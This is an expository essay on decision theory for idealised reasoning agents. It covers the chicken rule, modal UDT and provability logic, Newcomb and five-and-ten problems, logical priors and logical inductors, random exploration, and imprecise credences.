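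Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, showed how to use the chicken rule without an oracle when the natural proofs are known to have length at most L. If a proof of a wrong payoff were also no longer than L, it could be combined with a natural proof to refute "the agent takes this option" in slightly more than 2L. The agent therefore starts by checking all proofs up to this combined length, and if one predicts its action, it acts against the prediction. If the theory is sound, the agent finds no such proof. Every proof of a wrong payoff must then be longer than L, so the agent reaches the natural proofs first.

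A commenter objected that making the check longer changes the agent's program, which could make proofs about the agent longer. Nesov replied that L has to be a bound that still holds after the change. It does in Newcomb's problem, because the proof of Lemma 1 doesn't depend on the agent's internal workings.

Neither remedy helps a logically omniscient agent much. The program's decision is still provable, but only by a long proof, and Nesov says the best one can hope for is that the agent decides before it finds one. A logically omniscient agent cannot delay in this way because its beliefs are already deductively closed. If its decision is provable from its theory, it knows what it will do before it starts to choose. The oracle agent avoids this problem because its theory contains no proof of its decision, however long.

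Benson-Tilsen found that, among agents that test payoffs in a known order, only one search strategy guarantees the best option whatever the payoffs are. For every option, the agent must start by testing a payoff at least as high as any it could really get. This is a version of the chicken rule, because if PA proved that the agent does not take some option, the agent would record that starting payoff for it. Benson-Tilsen did not much like the result, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge and it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep the rule. He took the result as "some small evidence" that logically omniscient agents may need the rule.

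### When an option has no provable payoff

For Slepnev's agent, an option is optimal relative to S if S proves a payoff for every option and that option's payoff is the highest. The agent takes that option when there is one. This improves on the agents that a spurious proof could mislead.

The guarantee covers only some problems. Slepnev thought these were roughly the "fair" ones, in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does, though he had no strong argument for this. A world program can always reward or punish an agent for having a particular program, and no way of choosing does well in all such worlds. Even in less contrived problems, S may prove no payoff for some option, and then the second step fails. Slepnev said this often happens in games whose players have different programs or different payoffs, and that he had no good solution for them.

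It also happens in the three-option bet. Suppose S leaves φ undecided, even with an added assumption about which option the agent takes. (This can fail if φ is the statement that S is consistent, because the chicken rule ties S's consistency to the agent's choice.) Then S proves that c pays 3, but it proves no payoff for a or b, since those depend on φ. The agent needs a proven payoff for every option, so it stops without choosing and doesn't even get the 3.

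One commenter suggested that the agent should count a missing payoff as 0. Slepnev replied that this would work, but he would be uncomfortable calling such an agent optimal when some options have no provable payoff. In the bet, the agent would take c, the one option it can prove is not the highest-paying.

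## What does an agent that acts only on proofs do when they run out?

Slepnev's oracle agent stops without choosing if even one of its options has no provable payoff. A later version always acts. It takes the option with the best outcome it can prove, and if it can't prove an outcome for any option, it takes a default action that its programmer picked in advance. Slepnev described this version under his forum name, cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. Its developers call it modal UDT, after the modal logic they use to study it.

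The agent reasons from a theory S, for example PA, and has the answer to every question about what S proves. There are finitely many possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. The program has three steps:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome go through the options in a fixed order.
2. If S proves "if I take this option, I get this outcome", take that option and stop.
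3. If no such proof turns up for any outcome and option, take the default action.

This agent has no chicken rule, and Slepnev remarked that he could no longer remember why they had needed it. The agent tests the best outcome first, as in the only search strategy that Benson-Tilsen found reliable, and this order serves the same purpose as the rule.

If S is sound, the agent gets an outcome at least as good as any it can prove an option would bring. Suppose S proves that some option brings 10. The search ends at that sentence or an earlier one, and the earlier ones are all about outcomes of 10 or better. Because S is sound, the sentence the agent acts on is true, so the agent gets the outcome in that sentence.

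In the five-and-ten problem, the agent therefore takes the $10, whichever bill it tests first. The order affects only what S proves about the agent. If the agent tests the $10 first, it finds the natural proof immediately. S can prove that this happens, so it also proves that the agent doesn't take the $5 and, absurdly, that taking the $5 would bring $10. A commenter on cousin_it's post points out that such spurious proofs can exist only when the agent gets the best possible outcome, so they do no harm.

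### A circular definition with one solution

The agent's choice depends on what S proves about that choice, so its definition is circular. Circular definitions can lack a unique solution. "P is true exactly when P is false" has no solution, and "P is true exactly when P is true" has two.

Provability logic, or GL (after Gödel and Löb), deals with definitions like these. Its formulas consist of letters that stand for sentences, the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the symbol □ for "PA proves". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* builds it from ordinary propositional logic by adding two principles:

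- □(A → B) → (□A → □B): if PA proves "if A, then B" and also proves A, it proves B.
- □(□A → A) → □A: this is Löb's theorem, written as a formula.

GL also has the rule that if A is a theorem, so is □A. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic.

De Jongh and Sambin independently proved the fixed-point theorem in 1975. If the letter p occurs only inside □ in a formula A(p), then there is a formula B, without p, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B), and any two formulas with this property are provably equivalent. For example, Gödel's sentence is true exactly when PA does not prove it, so A(p) is ¬□p. The solution is ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent.

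Modal UDT satisfies the theorem's condition. The world's program may run the agent's program, and if the agent also ran the world's program, this could start an endless regress. The agent instead checks only what S proves about the world, so a formula stating when it takes an option mentions its choice only inside a □. *A primer on provability logic* states the theorem for several formulas at once, as an agent with several options requires. It adds that the solution is unique among all sentences of arithmetic, not only among those GL can express, so the formulas describe what the agent with the oracle does.

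A program can also compute the solution to problems stated in GL, so the agent doesn't need an oracle for them. No program can answer every question about what PA proves, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program can determine whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, using memory at most polynomial in the formula's length.

For formulas without letters, one can do the calculation by hand, using a list of cases numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. □P is true in a case exactly when P is true in all earlier cases. Case 0 has no earlier cases, so every □P is true there, including □⊥. This case represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. In case 1, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. PA proves a formula exactly when the formula is true in every case. The truth value of any such formula eventually stops changing along the list,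 and its final value is its actual truth value. For example, ¬□⊥ is false in case 0 and true in every later case, so it is true but PA does not prove it.

### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that uses proofs

The predictor in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* ran the agent's program. Suppose it instead looks for a proof in PA that the agent will take only the second box. If there is one, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in that box. Otherwise it leaves the box empty. The first box contains $1,000 as before.

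Assume that PA is sound and that the agent also reasons in PA and knows the set-up. Then the second box is empty. To see why, suppose PA proved that the agent takes one box. The predictor would fill the second box, and PA could prove this too, because whenever PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. PA would therefore prove "if I take both boxes, I get 1,001,000", which is the best outcome. Since PA is consistent, it would not also prove that the agent does not take one box, so nothing could end the search earlier. The agent would take both boxes, so PA would have proved something false, contradicting its soundness.

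This argument doesn't depend on the default action, so the box is empty whatever the default is. When the developers ran the problem on a computer, the output showed the agent taking its default action. They thought they had proved something different on a whiteboard, and found the mistake only after seeing the program's output.

The list of cases gives the same result. Suppose that for each outcome, the agent tests one box before both.

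| Case | Sentence the agent acts on | Agent takes | Second box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "if one box, then 1,001,000" | one box | full |
| 1 | "if both, then 1,001,000" | both | full |
| 2 | "if both, then 1,001,000" | both | empty |
| 3 | "if one box, then 1,000,000" | one box | empty |
| 4 and above | none | default | empty |

In case 0, everything is provable, so the agent acts on the first sentence it tests. In each later case, it acts on the first sentence that is true in all the earlier cases, and the box is full only if the agent took one box in all of those cases. Nothing changes from case 4 on, so what happens there is what really happens. The sentences "if one box, then 0" and "if both, then 1,000" are true but not provable, because the first is false in case 0 and the second is false in case 1.

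The agent gets nothing if its default is to take one box, and $1,000 if its default is to take both. A program that takes one box without any reasoning would get $1,000,000, because PA easily proves that it will take one box.

The agent does even worse if it tests taking both boxes before it tests taking one. The same kind of calculation shows that it then has a proof that taking one box pays $0, but no proof of exactly what taking both pays. It therefore takes one box and gets nothing, whatever its default is, even though PA proves that taking both pays at least $1,000.

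### The three-option bet

Assume again that S leaves φ undecided, even with an added assumption about which option the agent takes. In the three-option bet, S then proves a payoff only for c, which always pays 3. The agent finds no proof for the outcomes 10 and 8, then finds one for 3 and takes c.

This is better than stopping without choosing. But because the agent compares only proven outcomes, it would also take c if c were worth a hundredth of a point and option a were worth a million points when φ is true. The agent does not use its default here. If c were not available, it would have no proof about either remaining option and would take its default, which might yield nothing.

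The assumption about φ is needed. Let S be PA and let φ be "PA is consistent". If PA were inconsistent, the agent would take the first option it tests, and PA can prove this. So if a isn't the first option, PA proves "if I take a, then PA is consistent", and hence "if I take a, I get 10". The agent then takes a and gets 10. If a is the first option, this proof isn't available and the agent takes c. Its payoff therefore depends on the order in which a programmer happened to list the options.

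### Minimums, zeros and stronger axioms

One repair is to rank options by their provable minimum, the highest number m for which S proves "if I take this option, I get at least m". Abram Demski suggested something similar in a comment on cousin_it's post, using lower bounds on expected utility instead of exact values. This rule makes no difference in the three-option bet, where the minimums are 0, 0 and 3. If a pays 4 instead of 0 when φ is false, S proves that a pays more than c in either case. Modal UDT still takes c, because it has a proof of an exact payoff for c but not for a, while the provable-minimum rule takes a. In Newcomb's problem with the proof-based predictor, the provable-minimum rule takes both boxes and gets $1,000, regardless of the default and of which option it tests first.

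Another repair is to count an unprovable payoff as zero. This also leads the agent to choose c in the original bet, but only because of where the utility scale has its zero. Subtracting 5 from every payoff doesn't change how the options rank, but c then has a proven payoff of −2, so a and b, still counted as zero, look better.

The following table shows what each rule takes, if φ stays undecided in the same way and the agent breaks ties in alphabetical order.

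| Version of the bet | Modal UDT | Provable minimum | Unprovable payoffs count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | c | c | c |
| a pays 4 if φ is false | c | a | c |
| Every payoff lowered by 5 | c | c | a |

The provable-minimum rule is clearly the best of these three. It is also very cautious, much like the worst-case rules for sets of probabilities. It would choose a certain 3 over an option that pays a million if φ is true and 2.99 otherwise, however plausible φ is. Demski thought his suggestion might still be unrealistic because it doesn't use existing approaches to logical uncertainty. His later work with Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust* (2025), uses expected utility to study when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier research on this question considered agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion, and it ran into serious obstacles because of Löb's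 theorem.

The agent could also reason in a stronger theory by adding φ as an axiom. It can then prove that a pays 10, so if φ is true, it takes a in all three versions of the bet. But if φ is false, it takes a in the original bet and gets 0 instead of 3. The other repairs don't require the agent to accept anything it can't already prove. Someone could also offer the agent a new bet on a sentence that the stronger theory leaves undecided.

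### An axiom for every problem

A theorem shows that, for every problem in a large class, adding some true sentence to PA makes modal UDT get the best outcome that any agent can get in that problem. The class consists of problems that GL can express and in which any two agents that take the same option provably get the same outcome. This makes Slepnev's idea of a fair problem precise. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense if the predictor runs the agent's program, but not if it looks for proofs.

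In a fair problem, each option leads to one particular outcome, whoever takes it. The proof takes the list of these facts as the new axiom. The extended theory then proves that the best option leads to its outcome, so the search ends at that sentence or an earlier one. Because the extended theory is sound, the agent gets the outcome named in the sentence it acts on, and this is the best outcome any agent can get.

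This axiom is practically an answer key, which makes the theorem look rather empty, but *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* notes that a strong enough consistency axiom can replace it. Such axioms form a series that begins with "PA is consistent" and "PA does not prove its own inconsistency". The nth axiom rules out the first n cases in the list. If n is large enough, it rules out every case where the facts about the problem have not yet settled, and the extended theory proves the true outcome of each option.

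According to a related theorem, modal UDT does at least as well as a rival algorithm in a fair problem if modal UDT's theory proves which action the rival would take and what outcome the rival would get.

Under both theorems, the agent's designers still have to find a suitable theory. For problems in GL, they can calculate how large n must be, because the truth of every formula without propositional letters is computable. The three-option bet is a problem in GL only if φ is a formula of GL, like "PA is consistent". If φ is a conjecture about prime numbers, one can still add the true answer as an axiom, but there may be no way to find out which answer is true.

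### Problems that punish one algorithm

No single theory works for every fair problem. For any algorithm that acts on proofs in this way, one can construct a problem, known in work on modal UDT as an "evil" problem, that pays 5 to any agent that takes the option the algorithm would take in that same problem and 10 to any agent that takes a different one. This description is circular, but the fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has a solution. The problem is fair because the payoff depends only on the option taken, yet the algorithm always gets 5.

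Modal UDT reasoning in PA takes the option it tests first in the two-option "evil" problem built around it, and gets 5. An agent that adds the axiom "PA does not prove its own inconsistency" can prove that modal UDT takes that option, so it takes the other one and gets 10. But there is another evil problem built around this stronger agent.

Randomizing doesn't help either. If there are N options, the problem can reward the one the algorithm is least likely to take, so the algorithm's chance of taking it is at most 1/N.

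This isn't obviously a failure of the algorithm. The agent that gets 10 knows what the targeted agent takes, which the targeted agent itself doesn't know, but it need not be better at choosing. The targeted agent also couldn't have got 10 by choosing differently, because that choice would then have been penalized. These are convincing reasons not to blame the algorithm, but they don't change the result that for every fair problem some version of modal UDT does best, while no version does best in all of them.

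When a predictor uses proofs, even that weaker guarantee can fail. Two problems with the same two options show how. In the first, the agent succeeds if PA proves that it takes option 1, and in the second, it succeeds if PA proves that it takes option 2. A program that always takes option 1 succeeds in the first problem, and one that always takes option 2 succeeds in the second. But no algorithm that chooses by checking whether sentences are provable succeeds in both. PA can prove that if PA is inconsistent, every sentence the algorithm checks is provable, so the algorithm takes the same option in both problems. Success in both would require PA to prove that the algorithm takes different options. PA would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

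Stronger axioms don't help the agent in Newcomb's problem with the proof-based predictor either. Adding any number of axioms from the series only makes the table of cases start later, and the agent still ends up with the same default action and the same empty box. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an agent that moves to a stronger theory with each proof search. This agent can also do worse than one that always takes the same option when the environment uses proofs to predict the choice.

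### Taking five when ten was available

The most troubling example is a variant of the five-and-ten problem. The five-dollar bill always pays 5. The ten-dollar bill pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays 0. Any agent that takes the ten-dollar bill will get 10, because PA is sound and so can't prove that the agent doesn't take it. Yet modal UDT, reasoning in PA, takes the five-dollar bill.

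Suppose the agent tests the ten-dollar bill first. In case 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, so the agent takes the ten. PA also proves that the agent doesn't take it, so the ten pays 0. In case 1, the agent can't act on "if I take the ten, I get 10", because that sentence is false in case 0. It takes the five, as it does in every later case. "If I take the ten, I get 0" is therefore true in every case, and PA proves it. The agent has proofs that the ten pays 0 and that the five pays 5, so it takes the five.

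PA does not prove that the agent leaves the ten-dollar bill, because in case 0 the agent takes it. So the condition for paying 0 is not met, and taking the bill would actually have paid 10. The agent values the ten at 0 because it considers only cases in which it takes the ten, and in the only such case PA proves that it leaves the ten. If the agent tests the five-dollar bill first, it gets a different case with the same feature, and it again takes the five.

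An explicit chicken rule leads to the same mistake. The rule makes the agent take an option in the imaginary cases where PA proves that it won't, which ensures that PA can't rule out any option. If the payoff depends on whether such a proof exists, those cases give misleading information about the option.

In the three-option bet, the agent can tell that something is missing because S proves no payoff for a or b. Here it has exactly one proven payoff for each bill, and it would find no problem by deducing more in PA. A stronger theory may help. If the agent adds "PA is consistent" and tests the ten-dollar bill first, it takes the ten and gets 10. But if the bill's payoff depends on what the stronger theory proves, the agent takes the five again.

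Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environment needs an account of counterpossibles, which are claims about what would follow from something logically impossible. They discuss two approaches, one based on proof search and the other on graphical models. The example of the two bills shows that an agent can correctly prove "if I take this option, I get this payoff" without learning what the option would bring.

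## Can the agent give probabilities to what it cannot prove?

Modal UDT takes c in the three-option bet, however plausible φ is. An agent that assigned a probability to φ could compare all three options. But a logically omniscient agent already knows everything its theory proves, so it isn't obvious where this probability would come from.

### Weighting the completions

If a theory leaves φ undecided, φ is true in some of the theory's completions and false in others. Suppose the agent spreads a total weight of 1 over the completions and takes the probability of a sentence to be the total weight of the completions that contain it. These probabilities then obey three rules:

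1. If the theory proves a sentence, its probability is 1.
2. If the theory refutes a sentence, its probability is 0.
3. If the theory proves that two sentences are not both true, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities.

Probabilities that obey these rules are called coherent. Conversely, every coherent assignment comes from some weighting of the completions. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea of coherence to work that the logician Haim Gaifman published in 1964.

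Coherence alone allows any probability for a single undecided sentence, just as Jill could give q any probability, but it does limit the probabilities of sentences in combination. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. The probabilities of φ and ψ must then add up to at least 1. If an agent sold bets that pay $1 if φ is true for 20 cents, and the same bets on ψ for 30 cents, anyone could buy ten of each for $5 and be sure of collecting at least $10.

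In the three-option bet, let p be the probability of φ. The expected utilities are 10p for a, 8(1 − p) for b and 3 for c. Option a beats b when 10p > 8(1 − p), that is, when p > 4/9.

Option c is never best, because it beats a only if p is below 0.3 and beats b only if p is above 0.625. One can also show this without choosing a p. An agent that tosses a weighted coin to take a with probability 4/9 and b with probability 5/9 has an expected payoff of 40/9 (about 4.4) whether φ is true or false. A sure payoff must be higher than this to be best at any p. If c paid 5, for example, it would be best for p between 3/8 and 1/2.

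So every coherent weighting leads to a different choice from modal UDT's on this bet. Lowering every payoff by 5 doesn't change the choice, though it does under the rule that counts unprovable payoffs as zero. The agent only needs to know whether p is above or below 4/9, not its exact value.

### Building a theory at random

One way to get a weighting is to complete the theory at random, as Demski did in *Logical Prior Probability*. Starting from the agent's theory, the process runs as follows:

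1. Draw a sentence from a random generator that gives every sentence some chance.
2. If the sentence contradicts the theory together with the sentences kept so far, discard it. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of φ is the chance that the process keeps φ at some point. A theorem never contradicts anything kept, so the process is certain to keep it eventually. It never keeps a sentence that the theory refutes. If φ is undecided, the process eventually keeps φ, its negation, or something that implies one of them, which settles the question. Each run therefore produces a completion, which is why the probabilities are coherent. Every sentence that the theory doesn't refute has a positive probability, because it could be the first one drawn.

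No program can carry out the second step, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski gives a program that approximates the probabilities by searching longer and longer for contradictions. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes the exact process as needing a halting oracle. A logically omniscient agent does not need the approximation, because whenever a new sentence contradicts the sentences the process has kept, the agent's theory proves that they are not all true.

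Demski acknowledges a weakness in the process, which is that seeing more and more true instances of a generalisation doesn't push its probability to 1. For example, the machine Z runs forever exactly when set theory is consistent. If it does run forever, the agent can prove for every number n that Z hasn't halted after n steps. But "Z halts" contradicts none of these theorems, so the process may well draw it early and keep it.

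A later version draws computer programs instead of sentences. According to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Demski developed it with Benja Fallenstein and the post's author. Each program prints a list of sentences, which may be infinite, and the process keeps the whole list if it is consistent with everything kept so far, so it can add an infinite set of axioms all at once. The original process could try to do this with the single sentence "everything program T prints is true". However, *Why the Modified Demski Prior is better than the original* points out that it may first draw "not every sentence output by T is true", which can be consistent even if every sentence T prints is true.

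*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that the new version lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The post offers a proof sketch and acknowledges a gap at the end.

### Letting instances confirm a generalisation

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, start from the conditions they want probabilities to meet. They work in higher-order logic, which allows general claims about functions and properties as well as individual things. They require coherence and two further conditions.

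Under the Gaifman condition, the probability of "everything is F" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n things the language can name are all F. Under the Cournot condition, a sentence has positive probability if it has a "separating" model. Roughly, a model is separating if any two different functions in it differ on some input that the language can name.

Together, these conditions are exactly what an agent needs to learn generalisations from their instances. Because a generalisation implies all its instances, its probability given that the first n are true is its unconditional probability divided by the probability that all n are true. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability of the n instances falls towards that of the generalisation as n grows. The ratio therefore approaches 1, provided that the generalisation's unconditional probability is not zero, which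 the Cournot condition ensures.

To show that such probabilities exist, Hutter and colleagues list all sentences that have a separating model and choose one such model for each. They give the ith model weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the first gets 1/2, the second 1/6, and the third 1/12. These weights add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true.

The Gaifman condition gives every true sentence of pure arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. If Z runs forever, every instance of "Z has not halted after n steps" is a theorem and has probability 1. The condition then gives "Z runs forever" probability 1 too, even though the theory cannot prove it. Repeating this argument for more complicated sentences gives the general result. An agent with these probabilities always wins bets on arithmetic, but only because its probabilities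 already encode which sentences are true, and no mechanical rule can derive all of those truths from the theorems of PA or set theory.

The Gaifman condition also conflicts with non-dogmatism, the natural demand that every sentence the theory doesn't refute should have positive probability. If set theory is sound, it doesn't refute "Z halts", so non-dogmatism requires this sentence to have positive probability, but the Gaifman condition requires its probability to be 0.

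Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that computable methods that come close to meeting the Gaifman condition give very low probabilities to some true sentences. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises their result. Some sentences say that every number has a property that a program can check, as "Z runs forever" does. Others have the form "for every m there is an n such that ...", for example "for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes". If a computable method meets some plausible coherence requirements, and its probability for every true sentence of the simpler form tends to 1 as it checks more instances, then it eventually gives arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true sentences of the second form. If φ is one of these sentences and its probability is below 4/9, the agent takes b and gets nothing.

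This also applies to a logically omniscient agent that turns its theorems into probabilities by a mechanical rule, because a program could apply the same rule to the theorems it has found so far, and its answers would eventually settle on the agent's.

### The limit of a market

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Each day, their algorithm sets prices while a separate process lists more theorems. Traders, which are programs that run reasonably fast, buy and sell at these prices. A trader's possible gains and losses are those that the theorems listed so far don't rule out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The algorithm sets prices that no trader can exploit, and any sequence of prices with this property is called a logical inductor.

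The price on a given day represents what a limited reasoner should believe about things it has not yet worked out. For a logically omniscient agent, the relevant prices are the ones the market approaches in the limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, states that these limits exist and are coherent. If the price of φ kept rising and falling by some fixed amount, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. If a theorem's price stayed below $1, a trader could buy a share every day and profit on each.

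The limiting prices are also non-dogmatic, in that they are never zero for a sentence the theory doesn't refute. Suppose the price of such a sentence, φ, did fall towards zero. A trader could buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than $1 in total. Because φ might still be true, all the shares might still pay, so the trader's possible gain would have no limit. The trader could therefore exploit the prices, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can.

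This argument shows that the limit of φ's probability is above zero, but not how far above. The limit could be 0.9 or 0.01, and at 0.01 the agent would take b.

### Where logic stops

A theorem by Hutter and colleagues shows how much freedom coherence leaves the agent in assigning probabilities. The agent lists all sentences in some order and starts with a weight of 1. It divides this weight between "true" and "false" for the first sentence, in any proportion, then divides each part again for the second sentence, and so on through the list. The only restriction is that a combination of labels gets no weight once it contains a contradiction. The coherent probability assignments are exactly those that this procedure can produce.

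All three constructions leave something for a person to choose.

| Construction | Proved | Left to choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random theory | Coherent and non-dogmatic; a program can approximate it | How likely the generator is to draw each sentence |
| Weighted list of models | Coherent; instances can confirm any generalisation that has a separating model | The order of the list and the model for each sentence |
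| Limit of the market | Coherent and non-dogmatic; a program can approximate it | How much money each trader starts with |

*Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* makes another proposal, which is to pick the probabilities that score best for accuracy if an adversary chooses which model of the theory is the real one. Its author thinks Demski's original construction is better than this one.

The main objection to all this is that two equally coherent agents that know the same theorems and want the same things can choose opposite options for no good reason. In a workshop note, Hahn restates Demski's random-theory process with a generator that halves a sentence's chance of coming up for each additional symbol. As a simplified case, suppose that φ and "not φ" are the only sentences that can settle the question. "Not φ" is one symbol longer, so it is half as likely to come up first. This gives φ a probability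 of 2/3, and the agent takes a. If we rewrite the language so that a basic sentence ψ means what "not φ" used to mean, the old φ becomes "not ψ" and its probability drops to 1/3, so an agent using this language takes b.

One reply is that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. That may be true, but here simplicity depends on the choice of symbols. Solomonoff induction has a similar problem, because what counts as a short program depends on the programming language. The problem is partly solved there because predictions based on different languages converge as more data comes in. But if φ is a sentence like "Z runs forever", differences in the starting weights never go away, because the agent already has all the theorems it will ever have. Someone could argue that one language is more natural than the others, but the argument would have to come from outside logic.

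Another reply is to insist on non-dogmatism, which makes a difference when the stakes are high. If φ has any positive probability, a large enough prize makes option a best. For example, at a probability of 1/1000, a beats b once its prize exceeds 7,992, whereas at a probability of 0 no prize is enough. But 2/3 and 1/3 are both positive, so non-dogmatism doesn't help with the original bet.

Permissivists about rational belief hold that two people with the same evidence can reasonably have different degrees of belief. They would say that neither agent has made a mistake, just as two people who have never seen the yard can reasonably differ about whether there is a dog in it. This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it is less useful to someone who is designing the agent, or who has no probability for φ yet and wants to know which one to adopt.

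The objection is right that nothing in logic decides between the two weightings, but the agent will often have other reasons to prefer one. Mathematicians have used set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, which seems like a decent reason to give "Z runs forever" a probability well above 4/9. This argument is inductive, though, and how much it raises the probability depends on the weighting. For an undecided sentence with no such track record, the choice of weighting may be arbitrary. An agent that finds this unacceptable could use a set of weightings instead of a single one.

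### The probability of an option one will not take

The calculation for the three-option bet used the plain probability of φ, because whether φ is true does not depend on what the agent does. But in Newcomb's problem, the contents of the second box depend on the agent's own program, so an obvious approach is to use the probability of each payoff given the option the agent takes. The probability of X given Y is the probability of "X and Y" divided by the probability of Y.

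A logically omniscient agent that runs as an ordinary program knows which options it won't take, so it gives them probability 0. Demski and Garrabrant point out that conditioning on those options then means dividing by zero. A better weighting would not help, because every coherent weighting gives probability 0 to whatever the theory refutes.

Slepnev's chicken rule prevents the division by zero. If the theory is sound, it refutes none of the agent's options, so a non-dogmatic weighting gives each one a positive probability. But the probabilities may still be misleading. What the agent does depends on what its theory proves, so a completion in which the agent does something else must contain a false claim about what the theory proves. The agent uses only these completions to evaluate an option it will reject. The variant of the five-and-ten problem in which modal UDT leaves the ten-dollar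 bill shows how payoffs in such cases can differ from the real ones.

The forum post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a related failure in an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its payoff given each choice and takes the bill with the higher estimate. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and makes conditional bets, which are called off if their condition turns out false. Its bets about what happens if the agent takes the $5 are accurate, but its bets about the $10 make that choice look bad. The agent takes the $5, so the bets about the $10 are called off and the trader loses nothing. The trader can repeat this every day.

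A commenter replied that the agent could use what it can prove. This is correct for a logically omniscient agent that gives taking the $10 positive probability. The agent can prove that taking the $10 pays 10, so the expected payoff given that choice is 10 under every coherent weighting. The post's example is better read as an illustration of what can go wrong without such a proof.

### Exploring at random

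A popular remedy is to make the agent take every option with at least some small probability ε on each occasion, however bad the option looks. No option then has probability 0, and the agent sees what happens when it takes each one. The trader with most of the money now loses some of its bets about the $10. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* reports that the agent learns to take the $10 on all but roughly a fraction ε of days.

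The agent in the post explores pseudorandomly, meaning an ordinary computation decides when it explores. A limited reasoner may not be able to predict this computation, but a logically omniscient agent knows its result in advance, so on a day when it won't explore, it is again certain which options it won't take. It therefore needs real randomness, such as a coin toss whose result doesn't follow from anything it believes.

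Exploration does little harm in the three-option bet. At p = 1/2, the options are worth 5, 4 and 3, so taking b and c with probability ε each reduces the average payoff by 3ε, or 0.03 if ε is 1/100. Exploration is much worse if one of the options is disastrous. If ε is 1/1000, an agent that makes a thousand decisions, each with a disastrous option, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster.

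A commenter on the post asked whether the agent could avoid this drawback by believing that it might take each option, without ever doing so. Another replied that this would not stop the trader. The trader's bets are called off unless the agent takes the option, so the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes it.

A deeper problem is that an option taken at random may have different effects from the same option taken deliberately. The two can differ, for instance, in how long the agent takes to decide or how easily others can predict the choice. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor knows what the agent normally does but can't foresee its coin tosses. If the agent normally takes only the second box, the predictor fills it with $1,000,000. On the rare days when the agent takes both boxes at random, it gets $1,001,000. Taking both therefore looks $1,000 better, and the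 agent switches. Once it normally takes both, the predictor leaves the second box empty, so the agent gets nothing on the rare days when it takes only that box at random. It therefore keeps taking both and gets $1,000 on most days, instead of the $1,000,000 it used to get. The post describes essentially this failure, with a predictor that knows no more than the agent does.

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the other player tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. If the agent starts out cooperating, the other player doesn't predict its random defections, so the agent scores higher when it defects. The agent learns to defect, and the other player learns to expect it. Both end up worse off than before, but the agent doesn't connect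 the other player's defection with its own choice, because its random moves never affected the other player's predictions.

A predictor that can also foresee the random moves would remove this problem. It would leave the second box empty on exactly the days when the agent was about to take both, and the agent would then learn by exploring what its choice leads to. Whether exploration gives the right answer therefore depends on how much the predictor knows, which the agent may be unable to find out.

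## How can it choose without settling on one probability?

An agent that finds it arbitrary to adopt one weighting of the completions rather than another can keep several. Its beliefs then form a credal set, a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the set as a committee whose members each have a precise probability for every sentence. Suppose the agent keeps both of the weightings that gave φ a probability of 2/3 in one language and 1/3 in the other. Because only one of them makes φ more likely than not, the agent has no view on whether it is.

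### Why not just choose a number?

One defence of credal sets that applies even to a logically omniscient agent is that evidence can be too unspecific to support an exact probability. Elga (2010) explains this defence in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, although he goes on to reject it. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54%, seems unfounded, and a faster computer would not help. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, likewise holds that without new information, a probability may stay imprecise however long one reflects. Another defence, that real people lack the computing power to have an exact probability for everything, doesn't help a logically omniscient agent, because it has already drawn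 every conclusion it can.

Elga's example is about an ordinary fact, but the argument also applies to an undecided φ, because the agent's theory does not determine how much weight to give each completion.

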